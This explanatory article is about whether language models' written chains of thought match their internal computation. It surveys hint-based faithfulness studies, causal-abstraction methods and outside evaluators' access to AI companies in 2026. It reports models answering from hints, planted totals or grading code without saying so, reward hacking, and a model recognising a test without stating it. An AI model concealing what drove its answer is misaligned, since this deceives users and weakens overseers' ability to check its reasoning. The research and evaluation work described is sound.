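# Using mechanistic interpretability to check whether an AI model's stated reasoning matches its internal reasoning

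## Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write out reasons for their answers. Most recent models write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, and users can also ask for an explanation afterwards. Both count as stated reasoning. The model's internal reasoning is the computation that produces the answer, which consists of arithmetic on long lists of numbers inside the network. Stated reasoning may not match this computation, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it correctly describes the causes of the answer. Developers and safety researchers read chains of thought to catch errors, bias and misconduct, but they cannot tell from the text alone whether it describes what caused the answer or is only a plausible explanation.

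### How a transformer produces text

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. From then on the model keeps one running vector for every position in the text, the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers, typically dozens of them, and each layer adds to it in two steps:

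x′ = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Here x is the vector at one position as it enters the layer. The network's activations at a given layer and position are the numbers it holds there.

The feed-forward step works on each position alone, so attention has to do all the moving of information between positions. Each layer contains many attention heads, which run side by side. A head computes a query vector q at the current position, and a key vector k and a value vector at the current position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets:

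weight on position j = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights add up to one. The head averages the value vectors with these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. A 500-token reply takes 500 passes through the network. Because the draw is random, asking the same question twice can produce different written reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

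### Text that is both output and input

The model generates a chain of thought through this loop like any other text, and every later pass can attend to it, so it is part of the computation. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform, but later passes can build on intermediate results the model has written down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as a narrative about reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar description by Levy and colleagues, "externalized computational state".

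How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies by task. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short after each sentence and checked what answer the model then gave. If further sentences no longer change the answer, the model had probably already reached it, and the rest of the reasoning is post hoc. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), a plain-language summary from a Canadian AI institute, reports that removing text or inserting a mistake caused large drops in accuracy on difficult benchmarks, while on easy ones the models did about as well without any chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues warn against reading too much into either result, since post hoc reasoning can still be accurate and reasoning that affects the answer can still mislead.

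Written reasoning can mislead by omission. When a model produces the final letter of a multiple-choice answer, it attends to its written working but also directly to the question, including any remark there about which option is right. The remark can influence the answer directly. It can also influence the choice of words throughout the working, so that the argument reaches the suggested option without mentioning the remark. According to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, this happens because sentences in a chain of thought mostly help the model reach the answer, and naming the source of an influence may not help it do so.

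### Hints that change answers

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such omissions happen. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and models of that generation shifted towards the suggestion while their chains of thought gave other reasons for it. Chua and Evans measured how often models mention such influences in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (February 2025). They put a question to a model with and without a cue, for example "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B", and kept the cases where the cue switched the answer to B. A second model then judged whether the chain of thought described the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the professor cue's influence in 59% of these cases, against 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. When the cue was a user's follow-up, "Are you sure?",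 every model's rate was near zero.

The best-known version followed in April 2025, when Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer key in fake metadata, and a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answer. When a hint had evidently determined the answer, Claude mentioned it about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

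The same team tried to raise the faithfulness rate by training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, where written working should help. The rate rose, then levelled off at 28% on one question set and 20% on the other. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to take the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the set-ups were contrived and that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought.

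These percentages are less certain than they look, partly because they depend on the judge used to measure faithfulness. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the six hint types on twelve open-weight models in March 2026 and got acknowledgment rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the figure of Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model since 2025, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. In a companion paper, Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought, and their overall rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, could not reproduce the R1 numbers either. In its tests, Claude 3 Opus found much less faithfulness than Claude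 Opus 4.8 did when judging the same transcripts, and the older judge's result was close to the 2025 figure.

Later evidence supports the direction of the finding more than its size. According to Anthropic's documentation, several 2025 models used hints too rarely for the test to work, but the Redwood post found that all ten Claude models it tested, up to Fable 5, still followed hints, as did twenty other models. The GPT-5.6 models often followed incorrect hints and rarely mentioned them. However, for these and other recent closed models, the judge had only a summary of the reasoning, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of older models.

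The most recent figures come from *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026). They measured how often each of eleven models followed a simple hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often the model chose the same option without the hint. The difference was positive for all eleven models, ranging from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5.

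They also tried hints that require some calculation. One gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23, D is 3, and option A counts as 0. The sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, so the hint points to option C. For most models, the rate of following these hints without disclosing it fell close to the baseline, but Qwen3.5-122B was a clear exception at 17 points above it. This fits the argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that a model cannot conceal a computation it can only do in writing. The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that models are less inclined to act on a hint once they have spelled it out. The protection against concealment also varies by model. Most of the eleven models needed written working to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did, which is an early sign of a wider decline in how much models have to reveal in their text.

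Hints in an exam question are also an easier test of faithfulness than the emails and files an AI agent reads. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen open-weight models evidence of a user's leanings, such as political ones, and checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In their August 2026 results, every model recorded it less often when the evidence arrived through a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Rates also fell when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as a browsing history.

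### Ordinary questions

Unlike the experiments above, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planting anything. It used 4,834 pairs of mirrored factual questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" A consistent model must answer Yes to one and No to the other. When asked whether the Ajay River lies south of Salar de Arizaro, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered No. When asked the reverse, it dropped the hemisphere comparison, argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered No again.

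The researchers sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards Yes or No across that whole group of questions, and its errors favoured that same answer. The rates below come from the 2026 conference version of the paper and are for models from 2024 and 2025.

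| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
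| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000-token thinking budget | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024-token thinking budget | 0.04% |

Earlier versions of the study reported 3.2% to 19.6%, before the team tightened its filter for ambiguous questions, so part of the original effect came from ambiguity in the questions. The remaining effect is small for the better models but hard to dismiss. In a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model cited the same facts both times and changed only its argument, so those pairs can't be explained by the wording of a question changing which facts the model recalls.

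### What behaviour leaves open about one answer

A rate describes many answers, so it is of limited help to someone who wants to know whether the stated reasons for one particular answer, such as a loan refusal or a medical recommendation, are the real ones. Answers can change without any cue. Chua and Evans put the background rate at 1% to 5%. In the Redwood post, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were simply asked again questions they had got wrong, they answered correctly about 15% and 31% of the time, respectively. A single switch to a correct hinted option may therefore have nothing to do with the hint. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise define unfaithfulness over a pair of questions, and each chain of thought in the pair can look sound by itself. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows which cue to remove for the comparison.

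One of the Redwood transcripts illustrates the difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 was given a question about an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin, along with a snippet of grading code that marked B, a court-appointed guardian, as correct. In its chain of thought, the model argues at length for C, respecting her refusal, returns to the code several times, and concludes with C. In its visible response, it argues for B on grounds of prudence and liability, without mentioning the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning faithful, and Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful. The code very likely caused the model to answer B, but the transcript cannot confirm this, and running the question again only produces transcripts of other runs.

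Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse incomplete accounts with unfaithful ones. A transformer spreads its computation over many parts at once, and they argue that any account of it in sentences has to select and compress. Many chains of thought that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. The objection is a good reason to avoid the word "unfaithful", but an incomplete account still fails a reader who needed to know about the grading code. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that consistent behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation.

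### Looking inside, and who would do it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers train small classifiers to read information from activations, trace which earlier positions an attention head draws on, and alter activations to see whether the output changes. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Anthropic's researchers used tools like these and found Claude planning ahead for a rhyme, and sometimes constructing an argument to agree with a user.

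These methods can examine the specific run in dispute. In the insulin case, a researcher with R1's weights could feed the exact transcript back through the network and look for information from the grading code at the position where the model wrote B. The researcher could then suppress that information, leave the text unchanged, and see whether C becomes more likely. Arcuschin and colleagues took a small step in this direction when they found that the lean towards Yes or No was partly present in activations before the reasoning began. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case from Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6. The model declined to blackmail an engineer and gave ethical reasons, and its visible reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But a tool that translates activations into sentences indicated that the model represented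 the scenario as a test. Those sentences also come from a model, so they need checking too.

For most commercial models, this work requires material that developers keep secret, including the weights and often the full chain of thought. An expert comparator is an expert who, under confidentiality, compares a model's stated reasoning with evidence from inside the model and reports whether the two agree. The term describes a task rather than an established profession, and the people most likely to do it are interpretability researchers at AI companies, universities and outside evaluators. They would have to find out whether the reasons written for a given answer produced it, and whether anything missing from the text did. That question has to be made more precise before anyone can test it.

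## Turning a stated reason into a claim that can be tested

Suppose someone asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may write the same steps but give the sum as 32 cm, without mentioning the line. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this hypothetical case in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* to explain what a faithful chain of thought would need.

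The model's stated reason for writing 32 is that the sides add up to 32. That is a claim about arithmetic, and it is false, because 5, 12 and 13 add up to 30. An expert comparator needs to test a claim about the model, namely that it wrote 32 because it added 5, 12 and 13.

### Four conditions

One of the four conditions Barez and colleagues set for a faithful explanation is causal relevance, which applies to each written step. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation doesn't change the model's answer. For example, a model that copied 32 from the prompt would presumably have done so whether it had worked out the hypotenuse as 13 or 14.

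Causal dependence requires the conclusion to result from the written reasoning, not from an ulterior motive or a decision the model had already made. Completeness requires the explanation to disclose every critical cause. Under the paper's loose reading of this condition, a chain of thought need not match the internal computation one to one. Soundness requires the reasoning to meet the relevant standards, such as those of logic or the law.

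The paper is unclear about whether a faithful explanation must be sound. It calls soundness "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason badly, but then describes all four conditions as jointly necessary. In the July 2025 version, Barez and colleagues defined a faithful explanation as one that is procedurally correct and reflects the model's decision process. The closing definition in the November 2026 version drops correctness and requires only that the explanation identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. The later definition is better for a comparator. If a model really does add 5, 12 and 13 and gets 31, a chain of thought that shows this sum is a faithful record of a mistake. The comparator should report the mistake as a separate finding.

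### When a short account is true of a large computation

A list of every multiplication and addition a network performed is, in one sense, a complete causal explanation of its answer, but nobody can learn much from reading it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out when a much shorter account is also true of the same computation. Changes to the short account must correspond to changes in the network.

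To apply this, a researcher first writes the account as a small causal model. For the triangle it has two inputs, the legs a and b, and two equations:

c = √(a² + b²)

P = a + b + c

The researcher then pairs each variable with some part of the network's activations, along with a rule for translating those activations into a value such as 13. The account is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the pairing covers,

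τ(network after i) = account after ω(i)

Here τ maps the state of the network to values of a, b, c and P, and ω maps the intervention on the network to an intervention on the account. Changing the network and then using τ to read off the variables must give the same result as making the matching change in the equations.

The usual intervention is an interchange. The researcher runs the model on another triangle, with legs 6 and 8 and hypotenuse 10, records the activations paired with c, and inserts them into the run with legs 5 and 12. The equations now predict 5 + 12 + 10 = 27. Neither run would produce 27 by itself, so that answer is good evidence that the model uses these activations as the hypotenuse. If the model still answers 30, either the account is wrong or the researcher has paired c with the wrong activations. A model that writes out a chain of thought might also answer 30 because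 it read the 13 from its own text, so the intervention has to cover that route too.

Researchers repeat such swaps over many inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps in which the network's output matches the account. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the account is an exact abstraction of the network at 100%, and a lower percentage is the degree to which it is an approximate one.

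Agreement on ordinary outputs is a much weaker test, because two systems can give the same answer to every question and compute it differently. Geiger and colleagues make this criticism of LIME, a popular method that explains a model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs. Such a fit provides no evidence about what happens between input and output.

### Two explanations of 32

A comparator examining the transcript with the planted line needs at least one alternative to the stated reason. The obvious one is that the model copied the total from the prompt. Both explanations fit the text equally well, so the comparator has to find where their predictions differ.

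| Check | If the model added the sides | If the model copied the planted total |
|---|---|---|
| Look inside the model just before it writes 32 | Information about all three sides combines into a total of 32 | The 32 arrives from the planted line, perhaps alongside a correct total of 30 |
| Change the planted total to 34 | The model still writes 32 | The model writes 34 |
| Block information from the planted line | The model still writes 32 | The model probably writes 30 |
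| Replace the internal value of the hypotenuse, 13, with 10 | The model writes a smaller number | The model still writes 32 |

The stated reason is initially less plausible because it requires an addition error that happens to match the planted total. Running the question many times without the line would show how often the model makes that error on its own, while the checks in the table apply to this particular run.

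The comparator also has to test the disputed link, which is the one from the three sides to the 32. The closing sentence, "Therefore, the perimeter is 32 cm", depends on the "= 32 cm" in the model's last step under either explanation. If an expert changed that step to 40 and the conclusion also changed to 40, the expert would have confirmed a real causal dependence but would not have learned where the 32 came from.

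The results could also be mixed. If the planted line disturbs the addition instead of replacing it, blocking the line and changing the hypotenuse would each alter the answer. The stated reason would then be partly true but leave out a cause. Researchers should write down this possibility in advance, because otherwise either side could claim a mixed result as support.

A different definition of faithfulness would lead to a different check. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between how relevant information moves through the model's internal states and how the written text gradually expresses it. Under that definition, a comparator might look for a total of 32 inside the model well before the written steps reach it. Finding one would be suspicious, but without an intervention it would not show that the early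 32 caused the model to write 32.

### Correct, plausible and monitorable text

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with three other good qualities of a chain of thought.

A model can give a correct answer that its stated steps did not produce. Arcuschin and colleagues documented what they call silent error correction, and Barez and colleagues illustrate it with the same triangle. The model works out the hypotenuse as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without retracting the 16. The answer is right, but a reader who followed the steps literally would not reach it.

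Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it partly used something like a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues classify such explanations as incomplete, "lossy, not false". That seems too lenient here, because if the network did no carrying, the explanation described a procedure that never took place, which is worse than leaving out one that did.

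Monitorability is whether a reader can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its text. Someone who reads the triangle transcript up to "= 32 cm" can predict the final answer without knowing that it came from the prompt. Monitoring can also succeed when the text gives an incomplete explanation. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which chains of thought revealed reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it. To catch this, a monitor needs the text to contain some sign of the intention, but not the other causes of the behaviour.

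### How often researchers rely on faithful text

To find out how many researchers depend on the stronger property, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, dated 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. GPT-4o read up to 12,000 characters of excerpts from each paper, chosen partly by keywords such as "interpretability", and assigned the paper one of five levels. The lowest level was for papers that made no claim about interpretability. The top two were for papers with a method or safety argument that would fail if chains of thought did not reflect the model's computation, such as a system that diagnoses a model's errors by reading its reasoning.

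GPT-4o put 21.7% of the papers in those two levels: 18.6% for their methods and 3.1% for safety or deployment. Another 15.2% presented chains of thought to people as explanations without otherwise relying on them. The share in the top two levels was 40% for medical papers (14 of 35), 38% for autonomous systems (14 of 37) and 23% for law and finance (3 of 13). The overall share did not decline over the period.

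The headline figure of 21.7% is probably too high. One member of the team labelled 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two sets of labels were within one level of each other for 80% of the papers, but this is a lenient measure because a one-level difference can move a paper into or out of the top two levels. GPT-4o put ten papers in those levels that the human did not, and the human judged that nine of the ten made no interpretability claim. At that rate, GPT-4o would put about 22 of every 100 papers in the top two levels, so nearly half of those could be errors, although papers it missed would offset some of the overcount. The figures for individual fields, which the team checked by hand, are more reliable but are based on few papers. In the 2025 version, which reported 244 papers in 1,000, the share for autonomous systems was 63%. The sample also ends before most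 of the recent work on hints, so it cannot show whether researchers have since become more careful.

### How much detail a match requires

No explanation in words can include everything a network does, so the comparator has to decide what level of detail to test. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. In the triangle example, "the model copied the number 32" is similarly too narrow if the model would also have copied 34. "The prompt influenced the answer" is too broad, since the lengths of the legs are also in the prompt. "The model copied whatever total the planted line gave" describes the cause at a useful level of detail.

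More detailed accounts are also more likely to be wrong. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then used interchange interventions to test accounts of how it did so. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only their sum. In between, no account of the form "it adds two of the numbers first" fitted well, though adding the first two came closest. An account that gave only the final sum scored perfectly at every layer but did not describe the method. The researchers got better results by using different accounts for different inputs and leaving some inputs unexplained. Since no single step-by-step account they tested fitted well even for three-number sums in a small model, anyone comparing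 stated and internal reasoning should not expect every sentence of a long chain of thought to have a neat counterpart inside a much larger model.

Barez and colleagues want a chain of thought to work as an idealised causal model of the computation, and they cite the philosopher Will Fleisher's argument that such simplified models can give real understanding. They also describe a weaker standard, a "causal" chain of thought, whose steps correspond to activations that measurably affect later steps and the answer, but which may omit other important causes. "Causal" is a useful verdict for a comparator because it confirms the stated steps without implying that they are complete.

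In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava support their objection to hint tests with several experiments. They first reproduced the usual result. Across three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint when the model switched its answer. They then ran other tests on the chains of thought that had failed. One test replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% passed in many settings, and 60% in one. Another test used further training to remove individual reasoning steps from the model's weights, and counted the chain of thought as faithful if removing any one step changed the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half passed on every task and hint.

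These tests check whether the chain of thought, or some step in it, matters to the answer, while the hint test checks whether the text left out a known cause of the answer. A chain of thought can therefore pass these tests and fail the hint test.

The same applies to their mediation analysis, which splits a hint's influence into two parts:

direct effect = p(hint, old text) − p(no hint, old text)

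indirect effect = p(no hint, new text) − p(no hint, old text)

Here p is the average probability of the hinted answer, the old text is the reasoning the model writes without the hint, and the new text is the reasoning it writes when it is given the hint but doesn't mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task. The written reasoning therefore influenced the answer and was not just added after the decision. But it also passed on the influence of a hint it did not disclose, which would worry someone relying on it.

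Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence for honest compression comes from repeated sampling. If a model leaves out the hint to be brief, some of its other attempts should mention it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B, but below 50% for the other two small models. With hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference. The model that judged these mentions was weak. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. More attempts also give such a judge more chances to report a mention that isn't there, although the flat results for the other hints suggest that false reports don't fully explain the increase. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and weight-editing tests on cases where the hint's words never appeared, and their conclusions held. Even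 so, a person refused a loan has only one explanation to read, and a better one the model might have written doesn't help them.

Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests can overstate the problem, but that any notable degree of unfaithfulness "remains a dangerous risk". This addresses the stakes but doesn't resolve the dispute over measurement. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that a faithful explanation can leave things out. They differ over which omissions matter. Omitting the planted total in the triangle case clearly matters, because the total decided the answer and the model could have mentioned it in half a sentence.

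Barez and colleagues consider whether it is unreasonable to expect faithfulness from models, given that people rationalise their decisions too. They reply that in critical fields a person's reasons can be checked against other evidence, such as official documents, and that training can push a model to hide its objectives. They add that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways nobody may inspect a mind. This last point shows that faithfulness is practical to pursue, but not that every use needs it. A doctor may find a sound textbook argument for a diagnosis helpful even if the model actually matched the patient to similar cases in its training data. The same argument would mislead an engineer trying to predict which patients the model will misdiagnose.

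Geiger and colleagues let the user decide how faithful an interpretation must be, and suggest that some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful one for safety reasons while others need less. Anyone comparing a model's stated reason with its internal reasoning has to set the criteria before looking at any results, including which interventions to try, how closely the outputs must agree and what accuracy is good enough. A teacher who wants to know whether a triangle's perimeter is right can check the sum, but a developer who wants to know whether the model copies answers planted in its prompt should reject any account that leaves out the planted line, however well the rest of it matches.

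## What access the experts need and what they have been given

An expert comparator needs only an ordinary user's access to start checking whether a model copied the planted total of 32 in the triangle transcript. The comparator can change the total to 34 and see whether the answer changes with it. Finding out what happened inside the model just before it wrote 32 requires material that developers normally keep secret. A developer can grant this material in stages. Each stage allows a further comparison but also reveals something a competitor or attacker could use.

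| Access | Comparison it makes possible | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | How the answer changes when the prompt changes | Little beyond the public product |
| Summarised reasoning | Whether the published reasons fit those changes | The model's general approach to a problem |
| Full chain of thought | Whether the summary, or the text itself, leaves out a known cause | Text that competitors could train their own models on |
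| Description of the architecture | Which routes information could take from the prompt to the answer | Design choices |
| Output probabilities | How far one line of the prompt shifts the answer | The size of the last layer, and better material for copying the model |
| Activations and attention patterns | Whether the model held information that its text omits | How the model processes the inputs tested |
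| Intervention and gradients | Whether that information affected the answer | Clues for writing prompts that defeat safeguards |
| Weights | Any test of the internals, on any input | The model itself |
| Training data | Why the model may have learned to answer or explain itself this way | Data sources, private information and training methods |

Access need not come in this order. Experts who have the weights can compute the probabilities, activations and gradients themselves, but still lack the training data. A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let experts submit tests to run there. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Apollo Research and researchers from MIT, Harvard and elsewhere argue that looking inside a model gives greater confidence in claims about its safety than studying its answers alone. Apollo, which tests models for deception,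 summarises this argument in *All Science Papers*.

Output probabilities save a great deal of repetition. An expert who sees only answers has to run the same question many times. Estimating the chance of a 32 to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take

1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384 runs

for each version of the prompt. With output probabilities, a single pass gives the model's chance of writing 32 at that exact point in the text. If the chance were 0.95 with the planted line and 0.02 without it, with the written steps unchanged, the line would clearly have a direct effect on the answer. The test would miss any effect the line had on the steps themselves.

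Anyone who collects enough complete lists of a model's token scores can also work out the length of its final vector, which is part of the model's design. The model gets the scores by multiplying that vector by a fixed matrix. If the vector has 8,000 entries, the lists can vary in only 8,000 independent directions, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

An expert who has the model's weights and the exact text of a run can recompute the activations, so nobody has to save them during the run. The text must include any hidden instructions and the full chain of thought, because a summary would produce different activations. The recomputed activations match the originals apart from small rounding differences. For a 500-token reply from a model with 80 layers and 8,000-entry vectors, the residual stream comes to 320 million numbers.

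Gradients estimate how much a small change in each activation would raise or lower the score for 32. This helps the expert decide which activations to change in an intervention.

### A first check that needs no interpretability

Many companies show users a summary of the chain of thought, usually written by another model. Without knowing anything about the network, an expert who has both texts can check whether each reason in the summary appears in the full chain of thought, and whether the summary leaves out anything relevant to the answer, such as the planted total.

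If the planted line comes up in the full chain of thought but not in the summary, the summary is misleading and the expert can report it straight away. If the line comes up in neither, the comparison can't show whether it influenced the answer, and the expert has to test the model. Close agreement between the texts shows only that the summary is a fair account of the chain of thought, which may be incomplete.

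This simple check could catch serious omissions, such as the grading code that DeepSeek-R1 left out of its visible response in the insulin case. It could also show whether the summariser caused the omissions in some of the hint results for closed models such as GPT-5.6.

A summary can also change how certain a claim sounds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. An expert comparing two accounts of a model's reasoning should check whether either one omits uncertainty, as well as whether it omits reasons.

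### Models that anyone can examine

Anyone can run the whole procedure on an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, because the weights, architecture and full chain of thought are available. Nobody has to submit findings for redaction. Developers usually don't publish the training data, though a few do, including the makers of OLMo.

Cost is the main obstacle for the largest models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill seventy chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before it processes any tokens.

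For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and reading its internals as a proxy. That might help a company watch for dangerous topics, but it is a poor way to check a stated reason. Even if the smaller model added the sides of the triangle, the larger one could have copied the total.

### The agreements of 2026

Outside experts need a developer's permission to study its closed models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including full chains of thought. METR used this access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside these companies.

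In October, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement, which *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic explains there that it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams use. According to the terms quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic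 removed.

The exception for architectures could matter a great deal to an expert comparing stated and internal reasoning. The expert might use the layout of a model's attention layers to rule out an explanation, then have to publish the conclusion without that step. METR's access follows that of Anthropic's risk teams, so whether it can record activations or intervene on them presumably depends on whether they can. METR's job is also much wider than comparing stated and internal reasoning, covering Anthropic's risk assessments, incidents and safety practices.

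Another METR project at Anthropic shows how much evidence a company can remove when it has broader redaction rights. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

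In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the task, assessors can receive model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring records.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems |
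| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with full chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts |

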